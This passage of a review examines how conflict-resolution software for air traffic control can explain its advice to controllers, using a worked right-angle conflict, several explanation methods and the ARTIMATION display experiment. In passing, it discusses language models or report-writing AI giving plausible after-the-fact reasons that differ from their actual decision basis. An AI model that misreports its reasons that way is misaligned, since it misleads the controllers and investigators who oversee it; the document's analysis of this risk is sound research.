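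The interviews and trials suggest that operators need six kinds of information: the relevant traffic, the intended plan, the target miss distance, the time left to act, any constraints the software ignored, and the alternatives it rejected. The right-angle conflict illustrates each kind. Both aircraft again fly at 480 knots, and the software advises the northbound one to turn 15 degrees left because its route bends left after the crossing and this turn adds the least distance.

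**Relevant traffic** explains why an aircraft has to turn. Here the only relevant aircraft is the eastbound one, and highlighting it does not explain the choice between left and right. It does show the controller that no third aircraft affected the choice, so they can stop looking for one. Highlighting would explain more in busier traffic, as in the Swiss conflict from the AWARE project, where a third aircraft ruled out most of the manoeuvres.

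The **intended plan** comes closer to explaining the left turn. Suppose the screen draws the northbound aircraft's path as a left turn followed by a straight line to the first route point after the bend. The controller can see that the aircraft cuts a corner and may guess that distance mattered, but the path would look the same if the software had turned the aircraft left to pass behind the other one. The plan also shows where the aircraft resumes its route, which the controllers in Madrid specifically wanted. Without that point, the controller has to work out when to give the next instruction.

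The **target miss distance** can explain the size of a turn only if the screen shows both the distance the software requires and the distance it predicts. The advised turn leaves 7.4 nm, although the software requires only 5, which a turn of just over 10 degrees would achieve. The extra 2.4 nm is there because the software can't propose a smaller turn, but a controller who sees only the 7.4 might think the software adds a safety margin, the way controllers themselves do when they are busy. The distance doesn't explain the direction of the turn, because a right turn would also leave 7.4 nm.

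The controller also needs to know the **time left to act**. The two aircraft are approaching each other at 11.3 nm a minute, and a 15-degree turn keeps them at least 5 nm apart only if it begins within about 97 seconds. This deadline does not explain why the system chose the turn, but the controller needs it to decide whether there is time to ask for an explanation, consider another solution or deal with a more urgent problem first.

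Controllers need to know which **constraints the software ignored**, because those constraints may make its advice unsuitable. The software in the example has no weather data, so a storm to the left would not change its advice. The Madrid controllers complained that solutions should respect basic facts such as the highest altitude an aircraft can reach. Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues interviewed controllers in Southern California and argue more generally, in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, that a mathematically optimal resolution may not be the best one once human factors are considered. Controllers can learn about permanent gaps in training, but the screen has to show a temporary gap, such as a wind forecast that has failed to load, when it affects the advice.

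None of these five settles why the software chose left over right. For that, the controller needs to know how it compared the two.

### Comparing the advice with an alternative

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one solution over a particular alternative. De Rooij and colleagues think controllers will need such explanations when software suggests one of several safe instructions, and will need to understand them quickly. Fennedy and colleagues also recommend contrastive explanations, especially for alternatives the controller had in mind.

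The right answer depends on the alternative, even though the advice stays the same:

| Why turn the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left, and not… | Answer |
|---|---|
| leave both aircraft alone? | They would collide. |
| turn it 15 degrees right? | That also leaves 7.4 nm but adds more distance, because its route bends left. |
| turn the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees? | That also leaves 7.4 nm but adds more distance, because its route continues straight. |
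| turn it 10 degrees left? | The software considers only 15-degree turns. |
| climb it 1,000 feet? | The software does not consider changes of level. |

A 10-degree turn would leave only 4.9 nm of separation, which is a good reason for a controller not to try it. But the software never calculated that distance, so it can't be why the software didn't advise 10 degrees. A controller who thought it was the reason might expect the software to advise 10 degrees whenever that was enough, but the software never does.

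A ranked list of solutions, like the one in TAPAS, reveals only that the left turn came out on top. To explain the ranking, the system also has to report what made the difference. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, have built a method for doing this on ships. Their collision-avoidance software simulates many possible courses and speeds and gives each a total cost, which is the sum of separate costs for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules, departures from the planned course and speed, and so on. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To compare that manoeuvre with an alternative, the method finds the objective *f* for which

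*f*(alternative) − *f*(proposed manoeuvre)

is largest. It then translates this objective into terms that a ship's officer uses, such as the closest distance to the other vessel or the number of the rule, and puts the result into a short sentence.

Naming a single objective keeps the explanation short, but it can leave out another objective that the manoeuvre needed to win. Suppose the proposed manoeuvre beats an alternative by 3 points on course and 2 on collision risk but loses by 4 on speed, so it wins by 1 point overall. The explanation would include only the course, although the alternative would have won by 1 point without the difference in collision risk. The officer would also not learn that the software had accepted a worse score on speed, because the method leaves out objectives on which the alternative was better. EASA's guidance suggests that explanations might include such trade-offs.

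It is also hard to know which alternative to compare a proposal with. Jose and colleagues used the ship's original route and one other manoeuvre that they thought a seafarer would probably consider, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. A system in service would have to predict which alternative the operator has in mind or let the operator enter one, as controllers already do with "what-if" tools. Rules like "slower behind faster" could help with the prediction, but Guleria's eight controllers would often have needed different comparisons. Either way, the method couldn't be used to answer the question about climbing, because it can compare only manoeuvres that the software has evaluated.

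Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced deck officers, who each judged proposals in four simulated encounters. The officers' responses suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the software's objectives and were most valuable when several vessels were involved. But the comparisons could also add to their mental workload, and officers have the least attention to spare when there are several vessels. With only four participants, the study shows that the idea is worth testing but not how much it helps.

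### Live, on request or afterwards

Reading an explanation delays a controller's response to a conflict. In the right-angle example, every ten seconds of delay reduces the miss distance from a 15-degree turn by about a quarter of a mile. A controller who reads for half a minute before issuing the turn gets 6.6 nm instead of 7.4, which is still safe, but after two minutes the turn would no longer give a safe distance. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, make the general point that people must be able to take in a display at the pace of their work.

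Earlier advice gives operators more time to consider the reasons for it. EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) set out to compare lead times of 5, 10 and 15 minutes before a conflict. To gain time, Jose and colleagues' software simulates the next stretch of the voyage in five-second steps until it finds the point where the ship would leave its planned course or speed, and presents the explanation before the ship gets there. In both cases, the further ahead the system looks, the more likely the traffic is to change and the explanation to no longer apply.

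Many of those consulted favoured explanations on request. One controller in Fennedy's study imagined a "Why?" button that would show a line of text or highlight the relevant traffic, and others wanted to be able to switch explanations on and off. One said explanations should be available at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Jose and colleagues also suggest giving explanations on demand, or only in certain kinds of encounter, because explanations add to workload. Explanations on request would suit the controllers in Madrid, who expected to need little explanation during live traffic.

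The drawback of giving explanations on request is that people ask only when they notice something is unclear. Seven of the eight controllers in Fennedy's study would not want an explanation for advice they agreed with. But a controller can agree with the left turn because it takes the northbound aircraft behind the other one, even though the software chose it to save distance. This controller would never ask for an explanation, and would discover the misunderstanding only when the software advised a turn that took the aircraft in front.

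**Training and later review** are better times to correct such mistakes, since nobody has to issue an instruction in the next minute. The TAPAS participants wanted explanations in training, and largely stopped consulting them once they understood the tool's approach. Two controllers in Fennedy's study thought that learning from the AI, or finding out why it treated similar conflicts differently, mattered more after live operations than during them. Others suggested adding explanations to radar replays, which show the traffic as it was. Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard to support this kind of review. It keeps a history that users can replay, which links each conflict to the strategy the program chose from a ranked library.

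A review can also cover many conflicts at once, which helps show what rule the software follows. A single advisory can't show this, because one left turn is compatible with several rules. Comparing ten conflicts, including some where the shortest safe turn passes in front, would make it much easier to see that the software ranks turns by distance.

Explanations for official reports have to meet a stricter standard. All eight of Fennedy's controllers wanted explanations for this purpose, but two liked the idea that AI could write a report that protected them. A system that generates its explanation after the outcome is known could easily produce a plausible account that has little to do with the original choice. An investigator would need a record, made at the time, of the data the software had, the alternatives it considered and the criterion it used to choose between them. The controller's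 reasons for accepting the advice belong in a separate statement. Two of the controllers asked for something close to this when they insisted that a report should include their own point of view.

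## How can a system show why it chose a solution?

Software that works through explicit steps can save them, so its designers can show an operator the numbers or rules that produced an advisory. A neural network leaves no readable steps, so its designers have to work out afterwards what probably drove the choice. This reconstruction may be right, but someone has to check it against the software's behaviour.

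In the right-angle conflict, both aircraft fly at 480 knots. The software turns the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left because this adds the least distance to its route, which bends left later. A complete explanation would let the controller state that reason.

### Drawing the possible solutions

The solution space diagram surrounds one aircraft and marks which combinations of heading and speed would lead to a conflict. Borst and colleagues construct it from the positions and velocities of the aircraft. For the northbound aircraft, the steps are:

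1. Treat the eastbound aircraft as if it stood still, by subtracting its velocity from the northbound one's. Each minute, the northbound aircraft then moves 8 nm north and 8 nm west, which is 11.3 nm north-west, straight at the other aircraft.
2. Draw a circle of 5 nm around the eastbound aircraft, and two lines from the northbound aircraft that just touch it. Any relative motion between these lines breaks the separation minimum. The aircraft are 56.6 nm apart, so each line lies 5.1 degrees from the centre, because sin 5.1° = 5/56.6.
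3. Add the eastbound aircraft's velocity back. The lines form a triangle of relative velocities, but controllers give instructions about actual ones. This step moves the tip of the triangle 8 nm a minute to the east.
4. Keep only the speeds that the northbound aircraft can fly. Whatever the triangle covers within that range leads to a conflict, and the rest is free.

At 480 knots, the triangle covers every heading within about 10 degrees of north. That is twice the angle in step 2, because a turn rotates the line of approach by only half as much. To escape the triangle without turning, the northbound aircraft would have to slow to about 402 knots or accelerate to about 574. If it can fly only between 440 and 500 knots at that altitude, the controller can see that every speed available on its current heading lies inside the triangle, so a change of speed alone won't work.

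The triangle points roughly towards the other aircraft and widens as that aircraft comes closer. If nobody acted for two minutes, the triangle would cover about 17 degrees on each side, which is more than the advised turn.

The diagram shows which solutions would work, but not why the software chose one over another. Turns of 15 degrees to the left and to the right both lie in free space, equally far from the triangle, and the diagram gives no reason to prefer either. Borst and colleagues intend this because they want controllers to balance safety and efficiency themselves. The diagram explains more in dense traffic. If triangles from other aircraft covered every heading but one, the controller would know why the software had chosen that heading.

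The display calculates the diagram from the traffic, not from the software's computation, so the diagram would look the same if the software had picked a free heading at random. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, partly addressed this by giving the diagram to two learning systems as input, in a 128-by-64-pixel picture. One system learned to copy controllers' own solutions, and the other learned by trial and error to find efficient ones. A controller can look at the same picture the software received, but can't see how the software used it to choose a turn. Nunes and colleagues also point out that the diagram leaves out altitude and doesn't show when the aircraft should return to its route.

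*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a related display, the Travel Space Representation, which marks where a controller could safely place one extra turning point before the aircraft rejoins its route, within a limit on delay. Because the northbound route bends left, most of the turning points within that limit would lie to the left of the present track. This would give the controller a hint about distance that the solution space diagram can't give. Outside the laboratory, the Maastricht centre introduced a resolution display in 2024, LORD, based on the same concept as the diagram.

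### Showing what the software tried

Hurter and colleagues wanted controllers to see the search behind a solution. Their project, ARTIMATION, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a full set of flight paths, some changed and some not. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are, and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones to keep the search broad. Then it alters some paths, combines parts of different candidates, and scores the results again.

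In the right-angle conflict, turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left removes the conflict, adds little distance and takes few orders. Turning both aircraft 6 degrees left would also work, leaving 5.9 nm between them, but it would take about twice as many orders. Turning the northbound aircraft right would remove the conflict with the same number of orders as turning it left, but the route would be longer. A complete explanation would have to show that this difference in length is the reason for choosing left over right.

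**The heat map** combines the paths that the algorithm explored. The software blurs each path slightly and overlays them, so that safe paths build up into green areas and conflicting ones into red. The boundary between green and red shows the controller how long an aircraft can continue before it has to turn. In the example, green would spread to both sides of the northbound track, with red ahead. The map shows part of the actual computation, because the algorithm evaluated these paths as candidates. But it leaves out their scores, so it can't show why the algorithm chose left over right.

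Adding up the paths also hides which ones belong together. Turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left is safe if the eastbound one flies straight on, and turning the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees right is safe if the northbound one flies straight on. If both turn, their line of approach doesn't change, and they collide after about four minutes. A map could show both turns in green, and a controller who picked one green path for each aircraft could make this mistake. Uncoloured areas are also ambiguous, because the algorithm may not have searched there.

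**The storyboard** shows the solution as a series of pictures in time order and compares it with two alternatives. One works but is less efficient. The other is a "limit" solution, which shows what the controller would have to do if nobody acted until the last moment. In the example, the limit picture would show a left turn that starts after about 97 seconds and only just keeps the aircraft 5 nm apart. That picture shows how urgent the turn is, but not why the software chose it.

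The inefficient alternative comes closer to explaining the choice, if the designers pick a suitable one. A picture of the right turn, labelled with its extra distance, would show why the software didn't choose it. A picture of both aircraft turning 6 degrees would show only that the software avoids extra orders. The storyboard also doesn't show how the algorithm weighs an extra mile against an extra order, which the controller would need to know to predict its choices in other traffic. The controllers and students who tried the two displays found the plain solution easier to understand than either.

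### Estimating what influenced a learned system

In reinforcement learning, designers also write explicit criteria, as rewards and penalties used during training, but the finished software no longer refers to them. It is a policy, usually a neural network that turns a description of the traffic into an action. If such a network also turned the northbound aircraft left, the reason for that turn, as for any other, would be spread across thousands of numerical weights.

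Feature attribution estimates how strongly each input influenced the output. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, demonstrate it on a small problem: one aircraft crosses a 40-by-40 nm grid and must avoid a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the network can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or not at all. It estimates a value *Q* for each action, which is the total reward it expects to follow, and picks the action with the highest value. For each input *s*, the method then computes

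saliency = ∂*Q*max / ∂*s*,

which is how fast the value of the best action would change if that input changed slightly. A bar chart shows the results. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were longest, and towards the end the target dominated.

This pattern is weaker evidence of the network's reasons than it seems. The zone's position is fixed in this problem, so the network could not learn how a different position would matter. Its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may therefore reveal little about how it avoids the zone. The formula also applies only to the best action. In the right-angle conflict, a shorter distance between the aircraft would reduce the miss distance of a left turn and a right turn equally. The bar for that distance could be the longest on the chart even though the distance does not affect the choice between the turns. To explain the choice, the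 method would have to measure what changes the difference between the two values, *Q*(left) − *Q*(right). The direction of the route's bend should then stand out.

Scoring how much each input affects each possible action is a step towards showing why a system chose a solution. In *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Guo, Zhou and Wei studied networks that keep aircraft apart by telling them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. They made 1,000 small changes to the aircraft's positions and speeds and recorded how the probability of each action changed. In one case, an aircraft had another close ahead of it and a third behind. The network was more likely to speed it up if the aircraft behind came closer, and more likely to slow it down if it closed on the one ahead. The aircraft ahead was the nearest but had fairly low scores. Guo and colleagues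 suggest that this was because the middle aircraft was slower than those around it, so the traffic behind mattered more. The scores showed what the network was sensitive to, but the researchers had to work out why.

Attribution can also look more certain than it is. The Hawk program in the study by Procter and colleagues highlights aircraft that its rules have identified as a risk, so the highlighting shows a step in the program's computation. Highlighting the aircraft with the highest saliency scores might look the same on screen, but it would show an estimate of which aircraft most influenced the solution.

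A network's choices can be easier to examine if its designers divide the reward into parts and have the network estimate a value for each. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used this method, called reward decomposition, to study what a network had learned about conflicts between two aircraft. In the example, left and right might have equal values for separation, but left might have a better value for distance. The controller would then know why the network chose left. Reward decomposition resembles the method that Jose and colleagues use for ships, which compares the costs of two manoeuvres. But the ship's planner computes its costs from simulated paths, while the network's values are learned predictions. The values show why the network chose left, but the predicted saving in distance may be wrong.

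Another way to examine a network is to run it on altered traffic. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, mapped which action the software would take across a range of situations. In the example, such a map could show how far forward the northbound aircraft would have to be before the software stopped turning it left. Every point on the map is a real output, so nothing has to be reconstructed, but the viewer still has to infer the rule from the pattern. Hamm tested these maps together with two other techniques on 26 people from industry and research, and reports that understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task.

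### Fitting a decision tree to the network

Designers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network, then explain the simpler model instead. One such model is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to each situation until it reaches an action. Designers run the network in many situations, record its actions, and train the tree to choose the same ones. *Fidelity* is the share of situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

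Guo and colleagues did this for two networks in two simulated sectors. They used soft decision trees, in which each test weighs all the inputs together. To keep the display simple, they showed the operator only the most heavily weighted input at each test. For one aircraft that the network slowed down, the inputs shown were its own distance to its destination, another aircraft's distance to its destination, and the distance to the closest aircraft.

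A random guess would match the network a third of the time. The best trees of their preferred type did much better:

| Network and sector | Tree with one test | Best tree | Mismatches in 50 advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A, sector A | 68.5% | 78.6% | About 11 |
| D2MAV-A, sector B | 57.5% | 88.2% | About 6 |
| D2MAV-NC, sector A | 46.6% | 95.8% | About 2 |
| D2MAV-NC, sector B | 88.9% | 97.7% | About 1 |

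The last column follows from the fidelity. The networks choose a speed every 12 seconds, so an aircraft receives 50 advisories in ten minutes. Even the most faithful tree would give the wrong action about once per aircraft in that time, and a controller handles many aircraft at a time.

The figure of 97.7% is also less impressive than it looks next to guessing. A tree with one test has only two endings, so it can't produce all three actions, yet it matched the network 88.9% of the time in the same sector. Most situations must have been easy to predict. *ReShap* (2026), which fits trees to software that plays video games, includes an extreme case. One program took the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations, so its tree has no tests and a single ending. That tree would match the program every time without explaining anything. For conflict advice, fidelity in situations where the software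 has to choose between safe manoeuvres would be more informative than an average over all situations.

When the tree and the network disagree, the tree explains an action that the network didn't advise. The system can detect this by running both, and should then display no explanation. A tree that gives the same action as the network for a different reason is harder to detect, because its answer still counts as a success when fidelity is measured. In the example, one tree might test whether the northbound route bends left, and another whether a left turn takes the aircraft behind the other aircraft. If most aircraft in the recorded traffic satisfied both tests or neither, the two trees would have nearly the same fidelity. A controller who read the second tree would learn a familiar rule that the network doesn't follow.

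Larger trees can imitate a network more closely but are harder to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees up to 15 tests deep contain about 1,800 tests in total. An operator could follow the path for one decision, but nobody could learn the policy by reading the whole tree. A tree also normally ends in one of a few fixed actions, which is a problem when the system can choose a turn of any size. *ORCAID* (2026) instead puts a formula at each ending, then merges and simplifies the results into rules of the form "under these conditions, compute the action like this". These rules are shorter than a full tree, but they are still approximations.

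The mismatch disappears if the tree replaces the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) trains a network, then extracts a tree from it to make the decisions. It reports trees that achieved perfect reward in its tests. The path through the tree is then the actual computation behind each decision, but the tree must still be shown to control traffic well enough.

### Building software that records its reasons

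Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard so that nobody would have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards. It simulates the next hour of traffic and takes the earliest conflict it finds. It assigns the conflict to one of 36 classes, based on whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their tracks, and which is faster. Each class has a ranked list of strategies. Agent Mallard tries the top one by changing only the part of each flight plan that caused the conflict, and then simulates the whole sector again. If this creates new conflicts, it tries to solve those as well, up to three in a row. If it fails, it goes back and tries the next strategy. It accepts the first complete plan that keeps every aircraft safe. The record links the conflict and its class to the chosen strategy and the changed part of the plan.

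Mallard keeps aircraft on fixed parallel lanes instead of giving them free headings, so it wouldn't advise the left turn in the right-angle example. It would classify this conflict as level, crossing and similar in speed. The highest-ranked strategy on the published list moves aircraft to parallel lanes, but it is meant for head-on encounters. The next is a descent, so Mallard would probably try sending one aircraft down and stop there if the simulation showed no conflict.

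A controller might then ask why Mallard didn't propose a climb. The accurate answer is that Mallard never tried one, because a descent comes earlier in its list and worked. This could surprise a controller who expected a comparison. The controller might conclude that a climb was unsafe, or that a descent burned less fuel, when the software had established neither. The order of the list reflects the reasoning of the experts who helped to write it, so a useful explanation might have to include their reasons too.

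Other reasons for a choice are harder to see from the traffic. Mallard tests each plan against wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact, so it may reject a manoeuvre that looks safe on the radar screen. It may also skip a strategy because it has already moved that aircraft to the right and won't reverse the move until the danger has passed. If a strategy failed only because it caused a third conflict further on, the explanation has to trace the steps that led to that conflict. Kent and colleagues therefore plan two displays: a simple one for live traffic, with proposed paths and instructions, and a detailed one for training and review. They have built prototypes of both but have not yet tested how well the displays work for controllers.

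Solution-space path planning makes the possible solutions part of the algorithm. The algorithm by Zou and colleagues lays a grid over the sector and finds the points the aircraft could reach in a straight line without a conflict or too sharp a turn. It continues from the most promising points until it reaches the exit, looking for the path with the least delay. In tests on a Dutch sector, it took an average of 3.69 milliseconds per path, fast enough for a controller to enter an alternative and see the result at once.

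In the example, the display could show the free area on both sides of the eastbound aircraft and the delay along each path. The algorithm would choose the left path because it leads more directly to the exit. Both the area and the delays come from the search itself, so the controller could see on one display what else was possible and why the algorithm chose this path. The order of arrival might explain why the northbound aircraft had to move at all, because the algorithm treats aircraft already in the sector as moving obstacles and plans the newcomer's path around them. A controller who didn't know this might look in the geometry for a reason that isn't there.

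Zou and colleagues argue that this structure makes the algorithm easier to interpret, but they did not test it with users. In the dissertation *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou concludes that showing how a planning algorithm works can improve understanding, but that time pressure and workload may limit its use in operations.

The AWARE project uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a flight and the next point on its route. Pérez-Castán and colleagues explain that the graph supplies the assistant with flight plans, radar data, airspace information and weather. The tool that resolves conflicts is conventional software. It computes several possible changes for each aircraft, stores them separately and sends each one back to the conflict detector. The explanation can therefore draw on the facts about the flights in the graph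 and on the stored changes, which show what the tool did with those facts.

AWARE can send an aircraft straight to a later point on its route, but it can't propose a heading. For the northbound aircraft, a point beyond the bend lies to the left. If flying there meant a 15-degree turn, the tool would calculate a miss distance of 7.4 nm for a turn started now, 7.0 nm for one started after 15 seconds and 6.6 nm for one started after 30 seconds. All three meet the minimum, but the record would also show that the aircraft would pass within 10 nm of each other, which the tool marks as a situation of interest. If the controller asked why the tool hadn't chosen another safe route, it could look up the first criterion on which the two routes differed. The graph alone wouldn't be enough to explain the choice, because a fact such as "the route bends left" is a reason for it only if a rule uses that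 fact.

### Letting a language model write the reasons

Language models can turn any of these records into ordinary sentences. They can also choose the manoeuvre themselves, as they do for small drones in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026). How far a controller can rely on the explanation depends on whether the model is rewording a record or choosing the manoeuvre.

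If a language model chooses the manoeuvre, fluent wording is not evidence that the decision is sound. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared the transmissions of nine models with those of a human controller. The best set-up scored 0.31 for overlap in wording, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving the models a worked example brought eight of the nine closer to the controller's wording but did not improve their ratings from automated judges. The study concludes that the models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. Stronger models may make better decisions, but the reason given for a correct decision can still be false.

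In the right-angle conflict, a language model might advise the left turn and explain that it takes the northbound aircraft behind the other one. This is true, and most controllers would recognise the habit. An experimenter could test whether it was the model's reason by making the route bend right instead of left and changing nothing else. If the advice switched to a right turn, the bend must have mattered, although the explanation never mentioned it. The test would need many repetitions, because language models can give different answers to the same question. No published study appears to have run such a test on conflict advice. The nearest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues, who used exam questions and found that readers rated an argument written by a second model as more helpful than the first model's own reasoning trace, which suggests that controllers' approval would be a poor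 substitute for the test.

A language model can also explain a choice made by other software. *ReShap* instructs a language model to explain a network's decision by tracing its path through a fitted decision tree. The explanation may be wrong if the tree doesn't match the network or if the model misdescribes the tree. A model that receives only the advisory and the traffic has even less information, since it has to guess how the software ranks safe turns.

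The risk is smaller if the model receives the deciding criterion and the figures for both manoeuvres, because software can then check each statement in its explanation against the record. Jose and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by putting the planner's values into a fixed sentence. In the example, the template could read "left turn preferred: adds less distance than a right turn". This would sound mechanical, but it couldn't include a reason the planner never used.

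## Do added explanations improve reported understanding?

In the most direct test, controllers did not feel they understood the software's solution any better when the screen also explained it. Other experiments found some benefits, mainly when the display showed the deciding reason or saved people some work.

### The ARTIMATION experiment

ARTIMATION, the project behind the heat map and the storyboard, ran its tests between July and October 2022, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site. Hurter and colleagues compared the two displays with a plain one, which showed only the solution, but in detail. It drew the new flight paths, gave the smallest distance between the aircraft, and numbered the instructions in the order the controller should issue them.

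The 21 participants were 11 experts, with an average age of 41, and 10 students about to start work at a control centre. Seven of the experts were instructors and four were former controllers. The paper's abstract reverses the two group sizes, but its method section lists the 11 experts by job. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) also count 11 professionals and 10 students in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*.

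The researchers took traffic recorded in 2016, moved it to a fictitious sector and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic. Each participant used each display for three conflicts, the first as a warm-up, and the order of the displays varied between participants. Participants had 45 seconds to watch the traffic and 30 to 60 seconds to study the display. They later rated the two statements about understanding from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

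| Statement and type of conflict | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The same, hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| The same, hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

People rated their understanding of the solution lower with the explanations, and their understanding of the reason for it almost the same. The difficulty of the conflict mattered much more. Ratings for understanding the reason were 0.8 to 0.9 points lower for hard conflicts than for easy ones, whichever display people used.

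These averages almost certainly come from only nine of the experts. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figures as early results from nine experts. An average of 4.56 is also possible with nine whole-number ratings (41 divided by 9) but not with 21, where the nearest possible averages are 4.52 and 4.57. With nine people, the gap between 4.33 and 4.22 amounts to one person giving a score one point lower.

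The text of the 2024 paper gives different averages, which do fall as the displays become more elaborate:

| Group | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Hurter and colleagues describe these as ratings of how well people understood the way the software generated its advice, but the figures probably combine both statements. Otherwise, they would contradict the nearly identical scores in the first table. With the storyboard, the nine experts' average for understanding why was 3.83. If those nine were among the final 11, the group's average would still be 3.32, above 3.2, even if both newcomers gave the lowest possible score.

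The researchers also combined the two statements for their main statistical test, because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. Across all 21 participants, the plain solution scored significantly higher than the storyboard (p = .030), but not significantly higher than the heat map. Students gave higher ratings than experts (p = .018).

Combining the statements hides where the difference came from. Among the nine experts, the plain solution scored higher than the storyboard by an average of 0.89 points on ease and 0.06 points on understanding why. The significant result is therefore probably about how easy the solution was to read, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that explanations make the reasons less clear. The students' scores for each statement could confirm this, but the paper doesn't include them. The project's validation report may include them,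 but ARTIMATION (2022) restricts access to its files.

### Preferences and brain activity

When asked afterwards, all 11 experts said they preferred the plain display, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. The 2022 report had given the figure as eight of nine. Among the ten students, six preferred the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

Participants also rated the plain solution as more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001), based on whether they liked the interface and would want to use the tool. This difference came from the experts, as the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Experts also agreed with the proposed solutions less often than students did, most noticeably with the heat map. The published sentence on agreement gives a figure of 90 for the students, presumably a percentage, but breaks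 off before the experts' figure.

The participants also wore sensors that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers compared activity over the right and left sides of the forehead to calculate an "approach-withdrawal" index, which they treat as a sign of how acceptable a person finds something. The experts' result pointed the other way, with a higher index for the storyboard than for the plain solution, but the difference did not reach the usual threshold of .05 (p = .088). The students' index was highest with the heat map, but this result did not reach the threshold either.

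Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index recorded the experts' immediate reaction, before they compared the display with their usual tools or thought about using it at work. A new and colourful display might also hold people's interest whether or not they find it acceptable. Either way, the index was meant to measure acceptance, so it can't show that the storyboard helped the experts understand more than they reported.

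Another brain study gives some support to the idea that first reactions to a tool are partly emotional. Pushparaj, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the emotional and cognitive components of initial trust formation*, scanned controllers as they began using a simulated aid for detecting conflicts. The emotional component of trust produced more brain activity than the cognitive one. The study examined trust in a single aid, so it can't show which kind of display makes advice clearer.

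### Why the explanations might not have helped

Participants said that the plain display resembled the tools they already used. This familiarity may be why only the experts, who had used such tools for years, found it significantly more acceptable than the other displays. But familiarity doesn't fully explain the ratings for understanding, because the students had less experience with such tools and still rated the displays in the same order as the experts. Most of the students also preferred the plain display.

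Participants had little training, with one warm-up conflict per display in a session that took no more than two hours, including fitting the sensors and the final interview. They expected the storyboard to be the hardest to learn, rating it 2.78 out of 5 for ease of learning, compared with 4.11 for the plain solution. More practice might have closed the gap in ease of reading. It is unknown whether it would also have made the reasons clearer, and finding out would require a study in which controllers used the displays for days or weeks.

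Many participants worried that the displays would take too long to read. One expert said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal". In the experiment, however, participants had at least 30 seconds and no other traffic to handle. Lack of time may explain why the experts didn't want the displays at work, but it explains less well why the displays didn't make the system's reason clearer to participants in the experiment.

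The same applies to the use of single conflicts. Real controllers look after a whole sector, as the researchers point out, so they would have less attention to spare for an explanation. If anything, the explanations had a better chance of helping in the experiment than they would in real operations.

Clutter fits the ratings better. The heat map covered other information on the radar screen, and its coloured areas made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. It also used red, which controllers take as a signal to act immediately. These faults would make a solution harder to read without necessarily changing what people thought about the reason for it, and the nine experts' scores follow that pattern.

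Even a tidier version might not have helped, because neither display showed how the algorithm weighed flight path length against the number of instructions. The interviews suggest that the experts noticed this gap, as they were unsure which parameters the algorithm used. Some also remarked that it tended to move few aircraft, whereas they preferred to spread the changes so that no single flight was affected too much. Someone who isn't sure what the algorithm optimises can't fully explain its choices, yet the nine experts rated their understanding of why at 3.4 or more on average, even in hard conflicts. Some may have been rating how well they understood why the aircraft had to move at all. The experiment didn't include questions with right answers, which could have revealed this.

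In 2022, Hurter and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion, that more explanation increased trust and awareness of the situation, but their evidence was thin. Among nine people, average confidence in using the tool was 2.89 with the plain solution and 3.22 with the heat map, a total difference of three points. Across all 21 participants, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

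The 2024 paper recommends leaving explanations out when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them in training and in reviews after the event. Cocchioni and colleagues give similar advice, but they also state in one guideline that more transparency improves understanding of a system and its output. ARTIMATION's ratings don't support that, and the same paper reports that MAHALO, a larger project with working controllers, found no main effect of transparency.

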